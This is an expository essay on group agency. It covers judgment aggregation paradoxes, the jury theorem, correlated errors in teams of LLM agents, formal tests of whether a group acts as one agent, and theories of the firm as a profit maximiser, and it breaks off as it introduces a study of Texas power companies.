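A rational agent needs consistent beliefs as well as aims. Majority voting can give a group contradictory beliefs even when each member's beliefs are consistent. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) illustrates this with three experts who vote on forecasts for 2050: whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration (p), whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do (if p then q), and whether it will be ice-free (q).

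| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Expert 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Expert 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| **Majority** | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Expert 2 expects high concentrations but doubts that they would melt all the ice. Expert 3 accepts that high concentrations would melt it all but expects lower ones. Each expert's position makes sense, but the majority accepts p and that p leads to q, yet rejects q. If a shipping company asked the panel whether to plan for an open Arctic route, the vote on q would imply no, while the other two votes together would imply yes.

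Numerical estimates can clash in the same way. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
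| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| **Median** | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

Each expert's estimates of output per worker and workforce multiply to give that expert's GDP estimate, but the group's medians don't multiply in this way. The median output per worker of 106 thousand times the median workforce of 26 million is 2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. Averages are also inconsistent, since the average output per worker and average workforce imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, but the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

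Legal scholars first noticed in courts that a group's majority votes on related questions can contradict each other. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. Two of the three judges accept each point, but two of the three also reject liability. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes overrule a majority of its members.

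### What a consistent group has to give up

List and Pettit proved that other voting rules run into the same trouble. Their theorem resembles Arrow's, but it concerns connected judgments instead of rankings. Dietrich and List's version also covers numerical estimates. It applies whenever three or more judgments can contradict one another although any smaller selection of them would be consistent. In such cases no aggregation rule meets all six of these conditions:

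- The rule accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments.
- The group always reaches a judgment on every issue, and its judgments are consistent.
- Every member counts equally.
- When members split into two camps, the rule does not favour either camp's view because of its content.
- The group's judgment on an issue depends only on the members' judgments on that issue.
- If a member switches to the group's view, the group's view does not change.

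A group that gives up one of these can sometimes avoid contradiction, but it loses something else.

The group could give up the requirement to handle any combination of views. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that the paradox disappears if members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it all stand to one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. The climate panel cannot be ordered this way. Expert 1 is alone in their view of q, Expert 2 in their view of the link, and Expert 3 in their view of p, so all three would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. Nobody can guarantee that members' views will fit such an ordering, so the group needs another procedure for when they don't.

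A group can also leave some questions open. With three connected propositions, it could adopt a judgment only if more than two-thirds of its members share it. Fewer than a third then disagree with each judgment, so at least one member agrees with all three, and the three judgments must be consistent. But in the three-member climate panel, this rule requires unanimity, so the panel would have no view on any of its questions.

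Giving one member the decision always produces consistent judgments, but it ignores what the other members know. A less drastic remedy is to favour one answer. If the court requires all three judges to agree before it finds a contract, a breach or liability, it will find liability exactly when it finds both a contract and a breach. However, a single mistaken judge can then block any finding. This remedy also depends on how the questions are connected, and it would not work for the climate panel.

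Averaging violates the last condition. If half the members estimate 10 and half estimate 20, the average is 15, but it changes if one member switches to 15. A group that accepts this can average its members' estimates of two regions' sales and of total sales, and the average total will always equal the sum of the regional averages. When one quantity is the product of others, the averages may not be consistent, as the GDP example shows. A member can also move the average a long way by exaggerating.

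The most popular solution is to let the judgment on one issue depend on votes about others. Under a premise-based procedure, the group votes only on the premises and derives the rest. If the economists treat output per worker and employment as premises, their GDP forecast is 2,756 billion. The result depends on which variables they treat as premises. If they start from employment and GDP instead, output per worker is about 111,500 euros, an estimate none of them gave. In a court case, the law determines which questions are premises, but in an economy or a climate, where many variables affect one another, there may be no natural starting point.

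Groups that decide issues one at a time often let earlier decisions settle later ones. In an example from List and Pettit, a political party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and it can refuse only by breaking a promise or accepting a larger deficit. The order of decisions determines the result, as it did for the board of directors that voted in cycles. If the climate panel votes on p and the link first, it must accept q. If it votes on q and p first, it must reject the link, and if it votes on q and the link first, it must reject p.

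### Groups with views that their members reject

A premise-based procedure can commit a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of them doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase. Yet each claim has the support of two of the three, so if they vote on each claim separately, the company will buy the guard.

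In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit argue that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot generally be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition alone. Two groups whose members hold the same opinions may reach different conclusions because one votes on premises and the other does not. In their book *Group Agency*, they conclude that some groups are agents in their own right.

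They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that something is an agent if the best way to interpret its behaviour is to treat it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. On their account, a group that is an agent must keep its judgments consistent, form generally true beliefs from the evidence available to it, and have people who act on its behalf. Many groups have a reason to try to meet these conditions, because they must justify their decisions to members and outsiders. An observer who asked the three employees only whether to buy the guard would mispredict what their company does, but would predict it correctly by treating the company as reasoning from its own premises.

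Critics reply that only the employees believe or intend anything, and that what List and Pettit call the company's belief is the output of a rule applied to three people's votes. List and Pettit infer that nobody can predict a group's belief from its members' attitudes, because that belief may depend on the members' attitudes to other propositions. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) rejects this inference. Those other attitudes still belong to the members, so anyone who knows what the employees think about the danger, the guard and the pay, and knows the procedure, can work out that the company will buy the guard.

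The critics are right that the example can be fully explained at the level of individuals. But it does show that an analyst needs to know the procedure as well as the members' opinions to make a prediction. Whether the company "really" believes anything matters less to someone who only wants to predict behaviour, and Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion for a group agent does not depend on it.

Strategic voting causes a more practical problem. Suppose one employee thinks that the danger is serious and the loss of the pay rise is bearable, but that the guard is useless. If this employee votes honestly, the company buys the guard. If the employee instead votes that the danger is slight, the premise that it is serious fails by two votes to one, and the employee keeps the pay rise. The company's official position is then that the danger is slight, although two of its three members think it is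 serious. An observer who treated that position as the company's belief could badly mispredict its response to the next safety proposal. For this reason, some philosophers prefer to model such groups as several strategic players.

Voting rules differ in how much they reward lying. In the GDP example, the average estimate of output per worker is 103 thousand euros, and Expert 2 thinks the truth is 87 thousand. Expert 2 could bring the average down to 87 thousand by reporting 39 thousand. Under the median rule, a lower report would change nothing, and a report high enough to change the median would move it further from 87 thousand. But the median can produce contradictory estimates, and this conflict is general. Dietrich and List proved that when issues are connected in the way described above, every rule that meets the first four conditions on their list gives somebody an opportunity to shift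 a result by misreporting. Members may still be honest because they do not know how others will vote or because they care about telling the truth.

### When majorities are more accurate than their members

Consistent beliefs can still be false. The best-known argument that groups get closer to the truth is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose the members of a group vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability, which is above one half, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake does not change the probability of another's. If the number of members is odd, which prevents ties, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with its accuracy approaching 100%.

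For three members who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five members the figure is 83.7%, and with nine it is 90.1%. The theorem also implies that a majority is less accurate than a single member when each member is right less than half the time. If each of three members is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

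Large, accurate groups also avoid the discursive dilemma. The truth is consistent, so a group that is almost always right on every issue will almost never contradict itself. Dietrich and List proved a version of this for median estimates, but they call the assumptions very unrealistic. Members of real groups talk to one another, read the same reports and are misled by the same evidence.

Suppose five questions in six are straightforward, and each member gets them right 80% of the time. The sixth is misleading, and each member gets it right only 20% of the time. Each member is then right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right 76.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% if members had a 70% chance on every question. Adding members makes the majority more likely to be right on the straightforward questions but less likely to be right on the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy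 can never exceed five in six, or 83.3%.

### How many independent votes an AI team has

LLM agents have more in common than most jurors. They may be copies of one model, and even models from rival companies learn from overlapping text. Researchers often convert this overlap into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of members and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if one member's mistakes carry no information about another's, and 1 if they always fail together. Three members with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes. The equivalent number of independent votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the team is.

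Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. The predicted figure for nine models with independent errors was 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters.

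Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but ambiguity explains little of the result. On items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the models' answers amounted to only 2.7 effective votes. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would provide 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset. Kohli based this estimate on random draws from the pooled human answers, and people who had discussed the questions might have provided fewer.

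Correlation between voters can remove almost all the benefit of voting. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 among three language-model calls that produced trading signals, so the three calls together were worth only 1.03 independent votes. A majority of three independent calls of the same quality would have been right 64.9% of the time. The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single call.

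Asking one model the same question many times and taking a vote has a similar limit. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that, with more samples, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. More samples therefore do not help when that answer is wrong. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each attempt at a competition mathematics problem a different strategy, such as working backwards, to try to make the errors less alike, and concluded that this does not work.

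Discussion tends to make agents' answers more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small model answer questions, read one another's answers and revise their own, then measured how many effectively different answers remained. The number levelled off at about 1.2 on two multiple-choice tests and about 1.8 on mathematics problems. When 30 copies reviewed only their own earlier answers to the mathematics problems, about 6 different answers remained. The measure does not distinguish agreement on a right answer from agreement on a wrong one, so a low number is not necessarily bad. But an observer should not treat 30 agreeing agents as 30 pieces of evidence.

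Agents that nearly always agree are less likely to face the discursive dilemma, because the majority's judgments will usually match one member's. A team of copies may therefore look more like one agent than a human committee does. But its beliefs will be only about as consistent and accurate as one copy's.

Mixing models helps somewhat. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, teams drawn from three model families levelled off at about 1.8 to 2.9 effectively different answers, compared with 1.2 to 1.8 for copies of one model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the majority answers of teams chosen for diversity were wrong less often than those of teams of similar ability on all ten benchmarks, though often by less than one answer in a hundred.

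Picking models from different companies does not reliably give such diversity. The two models in Kohli's panel with the most similar errors came from Anthropic and Google. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim, and inferred from each model's internal activity which claims it accepted. With one method of reading that activity, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet pairs from different families still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, and with another method their share was slightly higher than that of same-family pairs.

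If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time even if their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises that to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Making the models more accurate can therefore matter as much as making their errors less correlated.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole team fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2% implied by the pairwise correlations. No vote among these models could have been right more than 94.8% of the time, because a vote can only select an answer that some member gives. The exact rate is uncertain with only 17 such problems, but Chen also found that joint failures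 exceeded the implied rate by a similar amount on coding tasks.

Most teams miss many questions that at least one member answers correctly, because the majority outvotes the members who are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

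A group can recover some of this lost knowledge by examining its members' reasons instead of counting their answers. Yang, Li and colleagues built a system that finds the step at which the agents' arguments diverge and has another model judge which branch has better support (*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, 2026). With small models, this raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average over majority voting. The judging model can share the team's errors, so they trained it not to favour a branch merely because most agents had taken it.

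## Testing whether a group behaves as one agent

An analyst can often observe only a group's behaviour, not how it combines its members' aims and beliefs. Jørgensen and colleagues turned their criterion for a group agent into a test for such cases. The test measures how well a simple model with one goal-directed player predicts what the group does, including after someone changes its circumstances. List and Pettit's richer notion of a group agent also requires the group to hold judgments and keep them consistent.

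A system can serve a goal by accident, so it matters how the system responds to changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares a firm that sets the most profitable price with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would probably change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects.

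### Comparing a detailed model with a simple one

The test starts with a detailed causal model of the members. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, so it can predict the effect of changing one. For the two shops in the pricing game, some variables record what happens in a round, such as each shop's price and profit. Others, called mechanisms, are the rules that determine how profit depends on the prices and how each manager chooses a price. One mechanism can depend on another. For example, a manager's best pricing rule depends on the profit table and on the other manager's rule. If the managers are rational players, the solutions of the detailed model are the Nash equilibria.

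The analyst then writes a simple model of the group, such as one owner who sets both prices to maximise total profit. Two translations go from the detailed model to the simple one. The first converts outcomes, so that the managers' two prices become the owner's single decision. The second converts changes, so that a new tax on shop A becomes a new term in the owner's profit.

The models match if it makes no difference whether the analyst translates before or after making a change:

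translation of (detailed model's outcomes after a change) = simple model's outcomes after (translation of the change).

This must hold for every change that has a translation, and when nothing changes. A strict version also requires every change the simple model allows to correspond to some change in the detailed one. The group is an agent if the models match and the single player in the simple model chooses rationally.

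Members who share a goal can fail this test. Suppose each manager earns a share of the two shops' total profit, which is 30 if both price high, 27 if only one does and 20 if neither does. Each manager does best to price high whatever the other does, so the one-owner model predicts correctly. Now suppose customers resent finding different prices in the two shops, so mixed prices bring in only 15. Both managers pricing high is still an equilibrium, but so is both pricing low, because a manager who raised one price alone would cut the total from 20 to 15. A single owner would price high in both shops, so the one-owner model would be wrong if the managers settled on low prices.

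Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with the same structure. They note that the two players would form a group agent if each chose assuming the other would adapt, because both would then aim for the best pair of actions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method for finding agents can make the opposite error, mistaking two agents with the same utility function for one.

### The actor and the critic

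A group can pass the test even if its members have different goals. One example is the actor-critic algorithm, a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's utility depends only on how accurate its prediction is, so it gains nothing from a high reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, whether or not the reward arrives.

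Suppose a robot arm can push or pull a drawer. Pushing leaves the drawer open with probability 0.2, and pulling leaves it open with probability 0.7. The chance of a reward is 0.9 if the drawer is open and 0.1 if it is shut. The critic's most accurate predictions are then

- push: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- pull: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

so the actor pulls. If an engineer reverses the rewards, so that a shut drawer is the better result, the predictions become 0.74 for pushing and 0.34 for pulling, and the actor pushes. A single agent that maximised expected reward would make the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the two models match for any such probabilities, so the pair acts as a reward maximiser although neither part is one.

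The proof resolves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues say the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019. If an analyst models only the critic as an agent, a standard method for analysing incentives implies that the system has no incentive to influence the drawer or the reward, yet in practice it clearly influences both. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a single-agent model would also describe the system accurately, but did not prove it.

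The result assumes that the critic learns new predictions after each change. If the engineer froze the critic and then reversed the rewards, the actor would keep pulling. The simple model leaves out the critic, so it cannot predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic.

### Five countries voting on pollution

Few real groups will match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how good an approximate match can be. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen's utility is

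aq − bq² − dT²,

where q is pollution in the citizen's own country and T is total pollution in all five. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes each extra unit less valuable, and the third is the damage from total pollution. The numbers a, b and d vary between citizens. Each country sets its pollution by one of three rules:

- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG):** citizens report their utility functions, and the country chooses the level that maximises the sum. Payments make honest reporting each citizen's best choice, as in the auction where the winner pays the lower bid.
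- **Median voting:** each citizen votes for a level, and the country adopts the median.
- **Random dictator:** the country draws one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences.

The researchers then intervened on preferences by lowering a for different citizens by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. The detailed model finds an equilibrium among all the citizens. The simple model has only five players, the countries, each with a utility function of the same form but with its own numbers A, B and D. A country's best response is

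q = A/(2B) − (D/B)T,

so only the ratios A/B and D/B matter. For VCG and median voting, the researchers estimated D/B from how a country's pollution changed when only foreigners' preferences changed. They trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into new values of A/B, and tested the model on 500 more. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay where it was before the intervention. The table gives the average error, added up over the five countries.

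| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under VCG, a country behaves exactly like one rational agent. Its citizens' utility functions add up to a function of the same form, with A equal to the sum of the a's, so the country maximises Harsanyi's formula with equal weights. The small remaining error occurs because the network learned the translation imperfectly.

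Median voting does not guarantee this. The median voter after an intervention may be a different person, who worries more or less about total pollution, so a fixed utility function may not describe the country exactly. But each country has between 99 and 412 citizens, so the new median voter probably resembles the old one, which would explain the low error.

Under the random dictator rule, each country does what a rational citizen would do, but the citizen changes from one draw to the next, so the country lacks a stable utility function. Ignoring damage, one citizen's ideal level can be more than three times another's. An intervention lowers *a* by at most 0.1, from a starting value between 0.35 and 0.65. Which citizen is drawn therefore affects the outcome far more than the intervention does, and no model that predicts a single number can do well.

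The good results for the other rules are weaker evidence than they seem. For any estimate of D/B, the simple model can reproduce any five pollution levels exactly if A/B is set to 2q + 2(D/B)T for each country. A flexible enough network could therefore fit any voting rule that responds predictably to preferences, even one that served no sensible aim. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that countries do not react.

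A harder comparison would be with a model that has no goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) made this comparison for a single object moving around a toy grid. It used the object's behaviour to calculate the probability of two descriptions, a "device" that maps inputs to outputs and an "agent" that optimises some function. Jørgensen and colleagues present their simulation as a proof of concept.

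### A utility function for any behaviour

All such tests face the problem that any behaviour maximises some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that just twitches. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. An analyst can construct a similar function for a fleeing army or a deadlocked committee.

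Jørgensen and colleagues respond by defining a "non-trivial" agent as one whose decision rule differs between at least two sets of circumstances, so that it sometimes acts differently even when its immediate observations are the same. This excludes systems that never adapt, such as the rock in the pipe. But a group that reacted haphazardly to every change would still pass if the analyst could give it a constant utility function, which assigns all outcomes the same number and so fits any behaviour. The analyst must therefore rule out such empty utility functions separately.

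In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score behaviour by how much better a utility function predicts it than chance does. They model a player that pursues the function with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible, and choose the level that best fits the behaviour. Suppose a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The best-fitting model gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A constant utility function scores 0, because it gives no reason to expect either direction.

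The twitching creature would still get a top score if utility could depend directly on its movements. An analyst can prevent this by letting utility depend only on the results of actions. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. The score also depends on which results the analyst measures, so a group may score misleadingly low if it pursues something the analyst does not measure.

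*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that such scores can never be objective, because they only indicate how well a formal model fits a system. This matters little for a criterion meant to predict behaviour. The paper raises a more serious problem about how finely to define a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese or any food, and these goals predict different behaviour if someone swaps the cheese for bread. Testing more kinds of change rules out some of the possible goals, but more than one always remains.

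The translation between the models needs limits too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied similar tests of whether a neural network implements a given algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task that such models cannot do.

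Jørgensen and colleagues put almost no restrictions on how an analyst translates changes, and say that any further limits should come from the application. In the voting simulation, one natural limit would be that each country's A/B depends only on its own citizens. Their network took the preferences of all 1,000 citizens as input, so a country's apparent preferences could change because foreigners' preferences had changed.

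### Groups whose members never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that, in some cases, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent in the simple model, whatever utility function the analyst tries. The theorem applies when the simple model matches the detailed one in the strict sense and two further conditions hold. First, every member involved in the group's decision must follow a fixed rule, which stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms. Second, the translation must preserve all the information the group has when it decides, so that different observations in the detailed model remain different in the simple one.

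Suppose two shops use pricing programs that nobody updates, and each program charges wealthy customers more. A new tax or competitor does not change what a given customer pays. Neither program adapts, so the pair does not adapt either. Without the condition on information, the simple model might record only that a customer had arrived, and an influx of wealthy customers could then be mistaken for a new pricing policy.

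The theorem does not cover groups whose members adapt, such as the rival sellers in the pricing game. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could one day help to show that AI systems are not colluding when they debate each other for a human judge. That would take a stronger theorem, because debaters that adjust their strategies to each other do not have fixed rules. LLM agents' weights usually stay fixed while they work, but the agents behave differently when they receive a message that conditions have changed. Whether the theorem applies to them depends on whether the analyst treats such messages as observations or as changes to the agents' decision rules.

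### What is still untested on LLM agents

Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying their method to LLM agents but have not done so. The closest experiment is in Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). In the main runs, groups of ten agents had to propose whole numbers that added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents correct their guesses in the same way, the total overshoots in one direction and then the other, so they need to take on different roles.

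Riedl measured synergy, meaning information about the group's future that the agents' guesses contain jointly but not separately. Groups showed signs of it under all three sets of instructions, but only agents given distinct personas and told to think about what the others might do developed stable, complementary differences that served the goal. This is evidence that prompts can make a set of agents more integrated, but it does not establish that one utility function predicts what the group will do under new conditions. Two rivals that constantly react to each other could also show synergy.

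An experimenter could run the missing test on the same game by choosing a utility function in advance, such as one that rewards reaching the target in few rounds. They would then add a penalty for large guesses and check whether the group changes its guesses as a single optimiser would. A mismatch might mean only that the agents lack the skill to reach the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem for single models by using subtasks to estimate what each model can do, then measuring how fully it uses those abilities on a larger task. Most of the models did not use them fully. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds controlled changes to the environment and looks for plans in an agent's internal activity, again for one agent at a time.

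The method compares the equilibria of the two models, so it is also harder to apply to groups that learn as they go. Agents that keep adjusting to one another may cycle through strategies without ever reaching an equilibrium.

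## Companies as profit maximisers

Economists assume that a company sets prices and output to maximise profit, and they rarely run a test like the one in the voting simulation. When critics object that managers don't think in terms of maximising profit, defenders of the assumption usually reply that this makes no difference.

### The "as if" defence

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, compared a firm to an expert billiard player. A physicist could predict the player's shots by calculating angles and forces. The player does no such calculation, but he would not be an expert if his shots were far from the calculated ones. Similarly, managers don't use calculus to set output, yet an economist may predict their output by supposing that they do. Friedman thought economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions.

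This comparison relies heavily on the player being an expert. Friedman thought that firms are good at making profits because competition removes those that are not. A manager may act from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", but a firm whose behaviour departs too far from what is profitable will lose money and close.

The economist Armen Alchian published a version of this argument in 1950. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) explains that Alchian believed firms cannot really maximise profit, because they know too little about the future. Markets nevertheless "adopt" the firms whose behaviour happens to suit the conditions. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Anyone who knew where the stations were could predict which road would still have traffic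 later, although no traveller had planned the route.

Firms can survive this kind of competition without maximising profits. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey, opens with a quotation from Alchian: "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A lax firm can last for decades if its rivals are lax too, and a reckless firm can outlast a careful one by luck. Competition can also be very slow to sort better firms from worse ones. Suppose two firms start at the same size and reinvest everything they earn, with one earning a 10% annual return and the other 8%. The better firm needs about 125 years to become ten times as large as the other. Alchian's argument is therefore most convincing where losses quickly put a firm out of business and conditions stay the same long enough for the sorting to finish.

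### The firm as a set of contracts

Jensen and Meckling (1976) described the firm as a legal fiction that ties together contracts among owners, managers, employees, lenders and suppliers, who all pursue their own interests. They argued that the firm has no aims of its own and that its behaviour, like a market's, is the equilibrium of many people's choices.

"Theory of the Firm" (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with Adam Smith's complaint that people who manage other people's money look after it carelessly. Suppose a manager who owns a whole company could spend $1,000 of its money on office furniture that she values at $800. She would lose $200, so she doesn't buy it. If she sells 30% of the shares, the furniture costs her only $700, so she buys it. Investors who expect this will offer less for the shares, so she bears the cost of her later overspending herself.

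This is a principal-agent problem. A principal has difficulty getting an agent to serve its aims when it cannot fully observe the agent's effort or information. *Back to Jensen and Meckling*, a set of University of Delaware lecture notes, divides the resulting "agency costs" into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and the loss that remains despite both.

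The problem can stop a firm from doing something that would benefit everyone in it. Suppose an owner hires an employee for a project that is worth 40 to the owner if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the employee tries and 0.4 otherwise, but the employee dislikes trying as much as losing 10. The owner sees whether the project succeeds but not whether the employee tried, so pay can depend only on success. Pay also cannot be negative, because the employee has no savings to hand over.

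Let b be the bonus for success. The employee expects 0.8b − 10 with effort and 0.4b without it, and so makes the effort only if

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, or b ≥ 25.

The owner has two sensible choices, a bonus of exactly 25 or no bonus at all.

| | Owner | Employee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 25, effort | 0.8 × (40 − 25) = 12 | 0.8 × 25 − 10 = 10 | 22 |
| No bonus, no effort | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | 0 | 16 |

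The owner offers no bonus, so the owner and the employee miss out on a joint gain of 6, since effort would add 16 to the project's expected value and cost the employee 10. The bonus would also reward successes that would have come without effort, so the owner would have to pay 20 on average, more than the 16 that effort adds. Effort raises the total whenever success is worth more than 25, but the owner pays for it only when success is worth at least 50. Between those values, the firm does not maximise the joint gain of its members.

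The owner and the employee would both sign a contract that required effort in return for a fixed wage of 13, which would leave the owner with 19 and the employee with 3. But nobody could enforce it, because nobody could tell whether the employee had made the effort. If the owner could observe effort through monitoring, they could pay the employee 10 for making it and keep 22 minus the cost of monitoring, so monitoring is worthwhile if it costs less than 6. If the employee had savings, the owner could instead sell them the project for between 16 and 22. The employee would then keep the full 40 from a success, and so would choose to make the effort.

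Everyone in this firm is a rational agent, and an outsider could still describe the firm as a single player who maximises the owner's profit. But the outsider would have to know that effort costs this player 20, not 10, and could learn this only by looking at the employee's incentives. An analyst who skipped this step would wrongly predict effort. The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that act on an owner's behalf.

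Lawyers also took up the contractual picture. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against Corporate Contractualism* criticises it as the intellectual foundation of shareholder primacy, the doctrine that managers should run a company for its shareholders. Where boards and courts follow this doctrine, they push companies towards the single goal that the textbook model assumes.

### Coalitions that follow rules

Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), also started from members with conflicting aims, but they doubted that anyone calculates an optimum. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," they wrote. In their account, the firm is a coalition whose members never fully settle their disputes. Sales staff want low prices and ample stock, while factory managers want long, steady production runs. The firm attends to these demands one at a time,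 as each becomes urgent. It treats each goal as a level to reach, and when it falls short, managers look for a remedy close to the symptom and stop at the first one that works.

Cyert and March tested this approach on one department of a large store. The buyer set ordinary prices by dividing an item's cost by 0.6 and rounding to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $6 sold for $9.95. A program that followed this rule predicted 188 of 197 prices to the cent. The rule is an excellent theory by Friedman's own standard, even though it involves no demand curve or maximisation.

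A defender of profit maximisation could reply that the store may have settled on 0.6 because it worked, since dividing cost by 0.6 maximises profit if a 1% price rise loses about 2.5% of sales. The two theories then predict the same prices as long as customers stay equally sensitive to price. If customers became more sensitive, a profit maximiser would cut its margins at once, while the buyer would keep dividing by 0.6 until something went wrong.

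### Power companies in Texas

To tell the theories apart, economists need to know a firm's costs, and they seldom do. They often infer costs from prices by assuming that the firm maximises profit, so they can't use the same prices to test that assumption. Electricity is an exception because power stations use similar technology and fuel prices are public. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, used cost data to check the behaviour of 35 firms in Texas.

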